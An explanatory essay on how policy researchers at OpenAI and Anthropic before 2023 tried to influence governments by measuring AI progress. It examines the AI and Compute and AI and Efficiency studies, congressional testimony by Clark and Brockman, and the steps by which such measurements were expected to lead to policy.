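# Measuring AI progress as a way to influence government: the strategy of policy researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic before 2023

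## The policy teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the problem they saw

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI systems. Between 2018 and 2022, OpenAI employed a small number of people to work on how societies should govern AI, and Anthropic did the same from 2021. In their work with governments, these people put much of their effort into measuring how fast AI was progressing, publishing the results, and urging governments to start measuring it themselves.

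Officials may have needed to see how AI was progressing before they could regulate it, which would have made measurement a sensible place to begin. Or measurement may have been an easy cause for a company to support, and may have crowded out arguments for rules that would have bound the companies. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing something about who the policy researchers were, who paid them and what they thought was wrong.

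A theory of change is an account of the steps by which people expect an activity to produce the result they want. A charity that hands out mosquito nets expects families to hang the nets, and expects fewer children to catch malaria as a result. If the families use the nets for fishing instead, the first step fails. The theory of change for AI measurement is roughly that a researcher publishes a trend, an official comes across it and believes it, and the official then acts differently because of it. Measurement, in the broad sense that Whittlestone and Clark (2021) use in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time to detect changes.

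### What a policy researcher at an AI company does

Lab policy researchers are staff of AI companies who study and argue about how societies should govern AI. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) reported having around 100 employees in three areas (capabilities, safety and policy) and defined the policy work as "ensuring appropriate governance for such systems". That definition is too broad to show what the policy staff did day to day.

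Some of the work was internal. In his October 2024 post *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, and with driving the company's first system cards, which describe a model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. An OpenAI policy researcher, whose undated remarks appear in SayIt's *Husan Chahal*, described the job as informing both the company and everyone else who matters in the field.

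The outward half of the teams' work was the part that reached governments. In an early 2019 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, Jack Clark called himself a translator and guessed that he spent half his time talking to policymakers and others about where the technology was heading. He said that companies usually have a lobbyist in the capital who knows politics and relays questions to an engineer at head office who knows the product, and that neither ends up well informed. Clark instead told policymakers directly where the technology might go over the next four or five years. OpenAI also had more conventional government-facing posts. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists Aalok Mehta as the company's US policy lead during the launches of DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT in 2022. The line between research and lobbying was therefore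 blurry, and Clark did both.

### The people

Clark appears here more often than anyone else. He was a technology journalist at Bloomberg until August 2016, when he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI (Business Insider, *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving to join Elon Musk's $1 billion AI company*). OpenAI made him Strategy and Communications Director, a job that included policy among other duties. He still held that title when he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018, and by early 2019 he was Policy Director. He later co-founded Anthropic, where he is head of policy, according to *About*, the biography on his website. Throughout, he wrote Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research. It had more than ten thousand readers according to his 2018 House of Representatives biography, and 70,000 according to a later figure from Clark.

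He was also a founding member in 2017 of the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University that collects data on AI research, performance and use. Its 2021 mission statement, which the OECD reproduces on its page for *Jack Clark*, lists policymakers first among the intended readers.

Miles Brundage came from academia. He was still a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018) appeared in late April 2018. Fortune (2024) reported that he had been at OpenAI for more than six years when he left in October 2024, so he must have joined around the middle of 2018. By his own account, he began as a research scientist on the Policy team and then became Head of Policy Research. He was also one of the few people discussed here who had worked in a government department, the US Department of Energy.

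Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, introduce Hernandez as a research scientist on OpenAI's Foresight team, which was a safety team rather than a policy team. He had been a data scientist at the video-streaming company Twitch and then a forecasting consultant to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He traces his interest partly to Douglas Hubbard's business book *How to Measure Anything*, from which Whittlestone and Clark also took their definition of measurement. Hernandez co-wrote *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's study of how much computation ("compute") companies were using to train their largest systems. His co-authors included Clark and Girish Sastry. According to MATS's *Girish Sastry*, Sastry worked on forecasting, security policy and the governance of compute on OpenAI's Policy Research team, but the profile gives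 no dates.

Deep Ganguli started and leads Anthropic's societal impacts team. On his own page, he describes his previous role as founding research director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), with which the AI Index worked increasingly closely. HAI's page *Deep Ganguli* gives his title as director of research programs.

Jess Whittlestone worked at neither company. When she and Clark wrote their 2021 paper, she was at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). She had earlier advised British government departments on their use of data and evidence, according to CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021). In March 2022 she became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. TIME quotes her as "somewhat skeptical" of the companies' promise that large social benefits will follow if the public lets them push ahead.

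### The companies they worked for

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with $1 billion in commitments from its funders and no need to earn a return (OpenAI 2015). In the spring of 2018 it published a Charter, which Clark attached to his testimony that April. The Charter defines OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. OpenAI also committed itself to staying at the cutting edge of AI, arguing that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It expected to publish less of its ordinary research over time, while sharing more work on safety, policy and standards. The Charter contains no commitment for or against government regulation.

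OpenAI changed its structure within a year because it needed money. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, cut back his commitment in early 2018, and Fortune (2019) described the non-profit as struggling against rivals that owned data centres. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the non-profit's board. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Most of the staff moved to the new company, and Microsoft invested in it that July.

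For most of the period the policy researchers worked for an organisation with outside investors, but Clark had asked Congress to measure AI eleven months before OpenAI LP existed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that investors' interests produced the strategy, because OpenAI was already building the technology it wanted officials to understand, and a non-profit can find regulation as inconvenient as a company does.

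Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and its president, his sister Daniela, had been vice-president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least nine more OpenAI employees who came with them. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million in funding in May, it listed *AI and Compute* among the team's earlier research. The team was still interested in measurement, and Clark's paper with Whittlestone followed in August.

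### Law and expertise in government, 2018 to 2022

The United States had no general AI law in these years, but members of Congress did take up particular harms. In 2019 Clark gave the example of a bill from Senator Ben Sasse against malicious deepfakes, which are convincing fake images and videos of real people. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators were still arguing over it at the end of 2022. Whittlestone wrote a comment on the proposal with six colleagues, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where she also worked.

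Until April 2021, neither Washington nor Brussels was considering a general AI bill that anyone could support or oppose, so an advocate of binding rules would have had to draft them. This is a defense against any charge that the lab staff neglected regulatory advocacy, meaning arguing publicly or privately for or against specific binding rules. The defense is weaker after that date, at least in Europe.

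Government had some technical expertise, but not much. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which by Clark's count produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995, the year it closed. In 2018 several federal bodies were looking at parts of AI, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards. NIST could do serious work when assigned it. In 2019 it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and published some 1,200 pages of analysis on how their accuracy varied between demographic groups. Elsewhere in government, people needed more basic information. Clark told 80,000 Hours that political staffers in every country he had visited had mentioned wanting more to read on AI. He was arguing for newsletters at the time and admitted he was biased because he wrote one, but his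 remark is consistent with the other evidence.

### The diagnosis

Clark and Whittlestone argued, most fully in their 2021 paper, that governments knew too little about AI to govern it. They write that facial recognition and deepfakes had spread through "mostly unregulated markets" and caught governments off guard, even though both had been in research and development for well over a decade. When officials wanted to know something, they convened a group of experts, which was slow and left nothing permanent behind.

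The argument depends on two ideas, information asymmetry and government capacity. An information asymmetry exists when companies know much more about their AI systems than the governments that might regulate them. Government capacity is the staff, skills, data and tools that a state has of its own, not borrowed from companies. Clark writes on his website that by solving the information asymmetry "we will naturally build the infrastructures necessary to maintain stability". This relies heavily on the assumption that those infrastructures would follow without a separate effort to build them.

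The term "asymmetry" also covers several kinds of ignorance that need different remedies. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) complained that makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. The obvious remedy is to require the companies to disclose them. But he also complained that robotics had no standard environments for testing, which left the companies nearly as ignorant as the officials. Only new research could fill that gap. Much of the information Whittlestone and Clark had in mind in 2021 was already public. AI researchers were publishing papers and test results, but governments had nobody whose job was to collect and read them. Hiring people to do this would help much more than a disclosure law.

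Hernandez also saw that politicians had no way to judge between people who said AI was the most important technology in the world and people who refused to discuss anything beyond what it could do today. He wanted "to ground the conversation in some measurements and evidence".

At least one of the lab researchers, Brundage, came to worry that knowing more about AI might not lead to more action. He wrote in 2024 that AI assessment might become very rigorous while policy still moved slowly, and pointed to the many warnings about pandemics that went unheeded before COVID.

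### Whose motives the record shows

Most of the documented evidence for why these people favoured measurement comes from Clark, who gave the testimony, co-wrote the paper, helped run the AI Index and explained his reasoning on his own website. He also worked at both companies, so where an OpenAI document and an Anthropic one agree, both may reflect his views. A claim about what the labs believed therefore needs a source other than Clark.

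Hernandez is a good example of this strategy. In 2020 he named politicians among the people his measurements should inform, and he described briefing Congress as taking the results "the last mile". Whittlestone publicly endorsed the whole argument, but that is evidence only of her own views. The evidence for Sastry and Ganguli is mostly their job titles and co-authored research. Sastry's work on forecasting fits the strategy, but he could also have done it simply out of curiosity about where AI was going.

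Brundage, one of the most senior policy researchers at OpenAI, does not seem to have always shared the enthusiasm for charting AI's progress. He recalled in 2024 that a few years earlier he had told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, that forecasting AI was not necessarily the best use of their time. He thought many of the policies worth adopting were much the same whatever the exact timeline. He later changed his mind because he concluded that most policymakers will not act unless they feel that a problem is urgent. His recollection is limited evidence, since forecasting is narrower than measurement and "a few years" is vague.

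## How published measurements were meant to move governments

Clark's public remarks and his colleagues' research fit a six-step chain that begins with research papers and ends with government action. Each step depends on an assumption.

| Step | Assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Choose something that anyone can count from public papers | What is easy to count is close to what governments need to know |
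| Compile the counts into a trend | The papers that give enough detail are a fair sample, and the estimates are accurate enough |
| Publish the trend as a graph | People outside AI research will read it correctly |
| Repeat it in hearings, briefings and newsletters | The researchers can reach officials, and repetition persuades them |
| Let officials see how fast AI is moving | The trend lasts, and officials draw the same conclusion as the researchers |
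| Expect governments to build expertise and then act | Knowing more leads to hiring, and hiring leads to decisions |

A failure at any step wastes the work before it. Even an accurate graph won't influence policy if no official sees it, or if every official sees it, agrees with it and then forgets it.

### Clark's description of the method

The plainest statement of the strategy comes from a Twitter thread that Clark, by then at Anthropic, started on 6 August 2022. He offered one "spicy take" about AI policy for every like he received, and wrote dozens. The Effective Altruism Forum has a selection, titled *Spicy takes about AI policy (Clark, 2022)*.

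Clark (2022) wrote that putting a number on a point is one of the most effective ways to advocate for it. He said he spent 30% of his life graphing data from arXiv, the website where AI researchers post their papers, because he thought the best way to change policy was to "create facts, then push them into the discourse". He thought listeners switched off when people relied on rhetoric and qualitative judgement.

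"Create facts" probably sounds worse than the practice was, because the raw numbers were already in the papers. No official was going to dig them out of dozens of appendices and add them up, but once somebody had, a staffer could repeat the result in a meeting. Whoever creates a fact also chooses which fact to create, and Clark was open about doing this as advocacy. The 30% figure is presumably a guess, given the format, but it suggests that making graphs was a large part of his job.

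The method also relied on persistence. Clark wrote that people wildly underestimate how much influence one person can have on policy, and that he had had "a decent amount of impact" by turning up and working on measurement and monitoring for several years. He found this fun and frightening. In the same thread, he complained that he kept repeating basic points, such as that academia was losing ground to industry, and that everyone would agree and then nothing would happen for years.

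Both remarks can be true if Clark won small things and lost large ones, but he did not say what his impact had been. He also wrote that half of his job was finding people who had vision, power and the ability to stay focused. So even by his account, a graph had little effect until it reached someone like that in government.

Clark also thought that people talked so much about AI's immediate problems, such as bias, partly because they could measure and audit them, whereas nobody had any idea what to do about the long-term ones. If he was right, choosing something because it can be counted draws attention to it even when the number is not the most important thing to know.

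### A worked example: *AI and Compute*

The best-known product of this approach is *AI and compute*, the study that Hernandez co-wrote and OpenAI published on 16 May 2018. It covers only the compute used in training, when a system learns from data.

OpenAI named better algorithms, more data and more compute as the three drivers of AI progress. It chose to measure compute mainly because the other two are difficult to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". It also had a better reason, since more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas. It counted the compute that went into a single system, rather than the speed of individual chips or the size of data centres, because it thought this number was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best systems were.

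The graph plots fifteen systems from 2012 onwards. Each had to be fairly well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and have enough published detail to estimate that compute. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations a second for one day, or about 10²⁰ operations.

OpenAI had two ways of making an estimate. The first was to count the operations directly:

operations = (multiply-adds to process one example) × 2 × 3 × (number of examples) × (number of passes through the data)

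The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The 3 is there because training runs each example forwards through the system and then works backwards to correct it, which takes about twice as much calculation again. For AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, the inputs are 0.75 billion multiply-adds, 1.2 million images and 90 passes. OpenAI gives the result as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (The rounded inputs actually multiply out to 0.0056, but nothing depends on the difference.)

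The second method was for papers that did not give enough detail to count operations. It starts from the hardware:

compute = (number of chips) × (top speed of each) × (days of training) × (share of top speed in actual use)

AlexNet's developers reported that training took between five and six days on two graphics chips (GPUs). Each chip had a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s, and OpenAI assumed that the developers got about a third of that in practice. That gives 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The results of the two methods differ by 7%.

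The two estimates do not always agree closely. OpenAI printed both for five systems, and the widest gap was for a 2016 project on neural architecture search, at 22 against 31 petaflop/s-days. Another large data point, for Google's translation system, depends on something close to a guess. OpenAI knew only that the production version had used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the research version, with one pass instead of ten. That implies 10 to 100 times more compute, so OpenAI multiplied the research version's compute by the geometric mean, about 32. OpenAI said it aimed for its estimates to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3.

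The headline result was that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The two figures describe the same growth. A 300,000-fold increase takes a little over 18 doublings, since 2¹⁸ is about 262,000. At 3.4 months each, that is 62 months, or just over five years, roughly the gap between AlexNet in late 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, in late 2017. Doubling every 3.4 months also means growing about 11-fold a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10.

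An error of a factor of 3 hardly matters in this case. If the AlexNet estimate was three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero estimate three times too high, the growth would be about 33,000-fold, with a doubling time of 4.1 months. If both errors went the other way, the doubling time would be 2.9 months. Either rate is far faster than Moore's Law, the old regularity in computer hardware that OpenAI used for comparison, which would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. A strength of the method is that when something grows this quickly, an outsider can get the main point right with public papers and a rough formula.

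The comparison with Moore's Law was less solid than the trend itself. AI Impacts, a project that studies how quickly AI might advance, quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's text in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. In that version, OpenAI gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute and assumed that Moore's Law meant a doubling every 18 months, which would have produced a 12-fold increase. OpenAI later changed the Moore's Law figures to two years and sevenfold. AI Impacts noted that it had not verified OpenAI's calculations, and I doubt many officials did.

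The graph's bigger weakness is what it leaves out. OpenAI included an appendix of important recent results that had used little compute, including *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and the language models that followed. That paper used 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute, while AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700, or 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. An official watching only the top of the graph in 2017 would have seen a Go program and missed the research that mattered most over the following five years.

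### What OpenAI wanted policymakers to do about it

The numbers were precise, but the request to policymakers was vague. In a 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start addressing AI safety and malicious use. "Foresight is essential to responsible policymaking", it said, and people should get ahead of these trends instead of reacting late. The post did not propose a law, an agency or a budget, and it ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI, including as policy researchers.

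OpenAI made a more definite request in an addendum, which *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) dates to 2019. OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that the compute used in well-known results doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's Law, and every 3.4 months afterwards. The older estimates are much rougher, and OpenAI aimed only to get their order of magnitude right. From these findings, OpenAI concluded that policymakers should consider giving more money to academic AI research, because some kinds of research were becoming too expensive for universities.

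A footnote to the addendum says that OpenAI had already asked Congress for this money in testimony that year, and had also asked NIST for shared computing clusters where academics and companies could test AI systems. The historical data therefore supported a request that OpenAI was already making. This is a legitimate way to use evidence, and most advocates do the same, but it suggests that the researchers did not wait for the measurements before deciding what to ask for.

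It was also a request that few people would oppose. More money for universities puts no duty on an AI company.

### Measuring algorithms: *AI and Efficiency*

Two years after the compute graph, Hernandez tried to measure one of the drivers of AI progress that OpenAI had called difficult to track. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which he wrote with Tom Brown in 2020, reports that training a system to match AlexNet's 2012 performance took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving every 16 months. Moore's Law would have cut the cost of compute by a factor of 11 over the same period.

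Hernandez and Brown took public versions of image-recognition systems from successive years and trained each until it matched AlexNet's score of 79.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A system gets credit for a picture if the correct label is among its five best guesses. They calculated the computation each system needed by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. EfficientNet needed the least. It took 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as many operations in each pass, which together give the factor of 44.

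Hernandez and Brown were careful about how much the 44-fold figure depended on their choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final score after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the improvement would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed out a training setting that had previously changed in sudden steps, which often altered their measurements by a factor of 2 to 4. The general conclusion still holds, since even a 30-fold gain implies that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved roughly every 17 or 18 months.

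The two studies' results can be multiplied. By 2018, each unit of compute did about 25 times as much as in 2012, and the largest projects used 300,000 times as many units, so they had the equivalent of 7.5 million times as much compute as the largest projects of 2012. Hernandez considered even this an underestimate, because it counts only the reduction in compute needed for things that AI could already do. It leaves out, for example, the algorithmic advance that made AlexNet possible.

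In the post's section on policy, OpenAI argued that a greater focus on measuring AI systems would improve policymaking. It suggested that officials who followed efficiency could develop accurate intuitions about the cost of using AI and how that cost would change. For example, a hypothetical system that costs $8 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later at this rate, even if chip prices did not fall. This matters to an official who expects the high price to keep a dangerous system out of most people's hands.

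The rate may not apply to a given system, because OpenAI had only a few data points on a few tasks and did not know how well the trend generalised. OpenAI had also seen much faster gains in other areas over shorter periods, including a 61-fold improvement in translation over three years.

Another reason Hernandez gave for trusting the number was that nobody had been trying to improve it. AI researchers mostly compete on performance, so the drop in the compute needed to match AlexNet was a by-product. He referred to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. OpenAI then announced that it would publicly track efficiency records and credit people who submitted new ones, which seems likely to encourage people to aim at the measure.

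### Getting the numbers to officials

In his interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez said the Foresight team studied the science behind machine learning and the large trends in the field. It wanted to inform politicians, but also researchers, people in industry and anyone deciding whether to work on AI. He also said the team was mostly former physicists, and that physicists just want to understand things. Influencing government was one purpose among several, and I see no reason to think the graphs depended on it.

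The team wrote its blog posts for all of these people at once, and Koehler remarked that a reader could get the main point from the first two sentences and the graph. Hernandez thought that a handful of two-to-four-page documents for readers who knew nothing about AI could have a high impact, even though researchers find them less exciting to write than new work. Clark and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, both testified to Congress about AI.

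Besides his newsletter and the AI Index, Clark had other routes to officials. He was an inaugural member of the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee and took part in working groups at the OECD, according to his website. Access to officials was probably the least doubtful step in the strategy.

It is less clear whether officials would know what to do with the graph, because Hernandez was not always sure himself. When Koehler asked what the compute trend implied about the speed of future progress, he said it had modestly raised his expectations, and that other people could reasonably disagree. Somebody who thought compute was the main driver might expect rapid progress while the trend lasted and a slowdown when it stopped. He said the measurement should be somewhere in people's arguments, but that it was "not really clear where they go".

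He was more confident about what the graph meant for particular audiences. He thought governments should give academics large amounts of compute, because otherwise university researchers could not check the work of the companies. He compared this compute to particle accelerators, which he would not want to be entirely in private hands. The head of a chip company could show investors the same graph as proof of demand. Because the graph could be used to support both research funding and a company's share price, it did not point officials towards any one policy.

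The trend did reach people who advise governments. In January 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, published *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief that reused OpenAI's title and data. It reproduced and extended the 3.4-month trend, and used it to make recommendations for policymakers. Some were for the task force for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which was working out how the United States should support AI researchers with compute, data and training.

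This is good evidence that the middle of the chain worked, because within four years a number from OpenAI's research had become the starting point for CSET's policy advice. The evidence is not entirely independent, since the brief thanks Girish Sastry, one of OpenAI's co-authors on the original study, for his comments. CSET is also not part of the government, so the brief does not show that any official changed a decision because of the trend.

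OpenAI used the trend to argue for more academic compute. Lohn and Musser did not expect the trend to last, so their advice was also different. They agreed that researchers needed better access to compute, but warned the NAIRR against treating it as the main way to help them. They put more weight on training people, visas for skilled immigrants, and access to large systems that companies had already built.

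### The trend slowed down

Lohn and Musser gave three reasons why compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. It would cost too much, there would not be enough chips, and developers would struggle to coordinate so many processors, because the processors have to keep passing results to each other, which causes congestion.

Using Google's advertised cloud prices, they estimated that the largest training run on the trend line would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would pass the GDP of the United States. Even if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, faster than it had recently been doing, the trend would reach US GDP only eleven months later.

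The chip shortage would arrive at about the same time. By the end of 2025, a single system on the trend line would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser admitted that their estimate of the number of chips was imprecise, but pointed out that a tenfold error would move the date by only a year, because the trend line rises about tenfold each year.

Lohn and Musser suspected that growth in training compute had already begun to slow, and their figures suggest that the slowdown started some time before. OpenAI reported that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser put the compute for GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, at 600,000 times AlexNet's. So the record doubled 18 times in five years, then only once in the next two and a half, when the 2018 trend would have produced almost nine doublings.

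Oddly, Lohn and Musser also wrote that the 3.4-month trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" until GPT-3. They compared GPT-3 with a trend line that predicted 20,000 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3's 3,640 was within a factor of six. If one extends the trend from AlphaGo Zero instead, GPT-3 falls short by a factor of about 200. I think the second comparison is more informative for an official who saw the graph in 2018 and wanted to know what was coming. But two reasonable methods give very different answers, which is a reason to be wary of extending exponential lines.

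Several paragraphs below the graph, OpenAI cautioned that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last. It claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident that this one would stop in the short term.

Growth then picked up again. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in late 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. OpenAI's series included Go programs and image recognition, so the two can be compared only roughly. Compute grew about 10,000-fold over the six years, whereas at the 2018 rate it would have grown more than two million-fold.

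Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last. Their forecast that progress would come to depend more on algorithms than on scale looks weaker, since Epoch AI still describes the story as "dominated by scale". Officials would have expected far too much growth if they believed the 2018 graph, and far too little if they took the 2022 brief as a sign that scaling was nearly over. Because a single graph goes out of date within a couple of years, this episode supports continued monitoring more than it supports publishing a trend once.

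### Compute does not predict what a system will be able to do

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described a second problem, which would remain even if the compute trend were perfectly steady. They wrote the paper partly for policymakers who want to understand and regulate AI.

A language model is trained to predict text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. As compute rises, loss falls roughly according to a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws, and companies can use them to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

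Officials want to know whether a model can write working malware or help somebody make a weapon, rather than what its loss is. Ganguli and colleagues argue that specific abilities like these are unpredictable even when a model's loss is predictable. GPT-3 is a mild example because, as Lohn and Musser point out, it could write passable computer code and simple music, although OpenAI had not set out to build a model that did either.

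Ganguli and colleagues also think the combination is dangerous. Companies can be fairly sure that a bigger model will be better overall, which gives them a reason to build it quickly. But they cannot tell which abilities it will have, so neither they nor anyone else can easily anticipate what will happen when people start to use it.

This is a serious objection to the first assumption in the chain, that what is easy to count is close to what governments need to know. An official can learn from a compute trend that larger systems are coming, and perhaps roughly when, but not which abilities they will have. The only way to find those out is to test each system after training. Clark accepted this in his 2022 thread, where he wrote that companies would have to find unwanted abilities between training a model and releasing it, and that doing so was incredibly difficult and might be impossible.

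The compute graph is still useful despite this objection. If abilities arrive unpredictably as systems grow, rapid growth is a good reason to start testing them. But testing requires access to the systems, skilled staff and a view about which abilities matter, and an outsider cannot get any of these by reading papers.

### From knowing to acting

The researchers offered the least argument for the last step in the chain, which Clark expected to follow "naturally". He wanted governments to learn before they did anything else because, he wrote in his thread, Western governments were so far behind the leading edge of AI that they did not know how to regulate it, and might not be able to. He also complained that officials were writing rules that required tests nobody yet knew how to carry out accurately, such as tests of whether a system was fair.

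That is a decent argument that governments need knowledge before they can regulate well, but it doesn't show that governments with the knowledge will regulate. *GPT2, Five Years On*, a LessWrong discussion of Clark's later retrospective on an early OpenAI language model, makes the more careful claim that a good base of facts seems to be necessary for a sensible discussion but doesn't guarantee one. I find this much easier to believe, but it doesn't explain the last step, from knowledge to regulation.

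Clark's thread suggests that the step might fail because of bad luck or vagueness. He called policy "a gigantic random number generator", in which some chance event gives a politician a firm opinion about AI that no later evidence changes. He also wrote that getting anything done requires being "wildly specific" about which agency will own a project and how the money will reach it. By that standard, OpenAI's addendum, which suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic research, was not a strong proposal.

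Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that people facing an uncertain risk spend too much time arguing about how likely it is, and too little on how likely it would have to be for them to act differently. He called that threshold a decision boundary. If a group agrees in advance what it would do at a 1% chance, a 5% chance and a 20% chance, its members can tell how each new piece of evidence bears on their decision, even while they disagree about the odds.

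Nobody at OpenAI tied the compute graph to a threshold for government action. Without one, an official could look at the graph, agree that AI was moving very fast, and have no particular reason to act right away. OpenAI could have proposed, for example, that once a training run passed some number of petaflop/s-days, the government should inspect the system, or at least require the developer to report it. That would have given officials a reason to keep following the graph and something to do when a training run passed the threshold. It would also have meant proposing a binding rule on companies like OpenAI.

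## What lab staff asked governments to measure, 2018 to 2022

OpenAI attached only a vague request to its compute graph, but its staff were more specific when they spoke to Congress. On 18 April 2018, four weeks before the graph came out, Clark testified to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology. He covered ethical norms, the workforce and measurement, and made the most requests about measurement.

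### The four gaps and Clark's remedies

Clark had learned from working on the AI Index how much basic information was missing. He told the subcommittee about the secrecy around self-driving cars and the lack of standard robotics tests. He also said that states and countries had little information about where governments and companies were using AI, and that hardly anyone was coordinating evaluations of whether AI was ready for fields such as healthcare.

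He described only self-driving car developers as secretive, and OpenAI was not one of them. These companies thought that publishing their figures would reveal proprietary data.

Clark's first remedy was more public competitions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, and another Pentagon unit had just released a dataset called xView. Clark suggested new contests in robot manufacturing, drone navigation, and the safety and predictability of AI systems. A competition gives every entrant the same task and scoring, so it produces comparable results, which robotics lacked. He also recommended competitions as a way to speed up commercial progress, so the government would have accelerated the technology while measuring it.

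Clark also wanted long-term funding for measurement, and suggested that Congress might make one agency the "pre-eminent measurer of AI". He thought NIST was a logical choice. DARPA, NIST and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, were each already doing part of the job, and Clark had contributed to a GAO report on AI that came out that March. He expected officials who measured AI to learn more about it, which would help them write better policy.

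Clark's third idea, which he called unconventional and put as a question, was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written about 30 reports a year for Congress until it closed in 1995. He valued it for being bipartisan and led by science. NIST can establish how accurate a system is, but the Office could also have advised a committee on what to do about it. Clark said that even if Congress left the Office closed, it was a useful model of what a body with a strong mandate could do.

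Finally, he asked for a joint effort in which each agency would measure and forecast AI in its own area. He singled out the effect on jobs because existing forecasts were far apart. For 2020, the World Economic Forum expected a net loss, with AI destroying about 7 million jobs and creating 2 million, while the research firm Gartner expected a net gain, with 1.8 million jobs destroyed and 2.3 million created.

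These remedies would have filled some of the gaps better than others. Competitions would have given robotics the standard tests it lacked. Agencies could have surveyed the use of AI, and some were already judging individual products. In May 2018, for example, the Food and Drug Administration approved an algorithm that helps doctors find wrist fractures. But nothing on Clark's list would have forced the self-driving car companies to disclose their figures.

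He gave the members advice that worked against his own influence. He said that however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, the surest way to get a correct view of a subject was to learn about it yourself.

### What the subcommittee did

The news site FedScoop reported that the lawmakers and witnesses agreed the government needed metrics to understand what AI could do. The white paper that the subcommittee's leaders published that September is better evidence, because people can agree at a hearing without committing to anything.

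In *Rise of the Machines*, Hurd and Kelly (2018) put higher federal spending on research and development first. They supported this by quoting executives at Nvidia and Intel, which both sell AI chips. They also thought it critical for the government to get better at understanding AI and managing its risks, which is close to Clark's argument. But they drew on a series of hearings and on meetings with many other experts, so nobody can tell how much of this came from Clark.

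In 2020, Congress created a White House office to coordinate AI policy across agencies and directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. This gave NIST a larger role in AI, as Clark had wanted, although neither the office nor the framework measures anything. The think tank also judged that the government had carried out its AI laws and orders poorly.

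### Brockman's testimony, June 2018

Ten weeks after Clark's appearance, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testified to two subcommittees of the House Science Committee. The hearing's stated purpose was to understand the state of AI and the difference between narrow and general systems (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018).

In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman told members of Congress about OpenAI's compute trend, with a graph that was only six weeks old. He said that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was tracking more than 45 start-ups working on new AI hardware. The trend slowed soon afterwards. His more cautious claim, that the technology allowed for substantial increases in compute for at least another five years, has proved more accurate.

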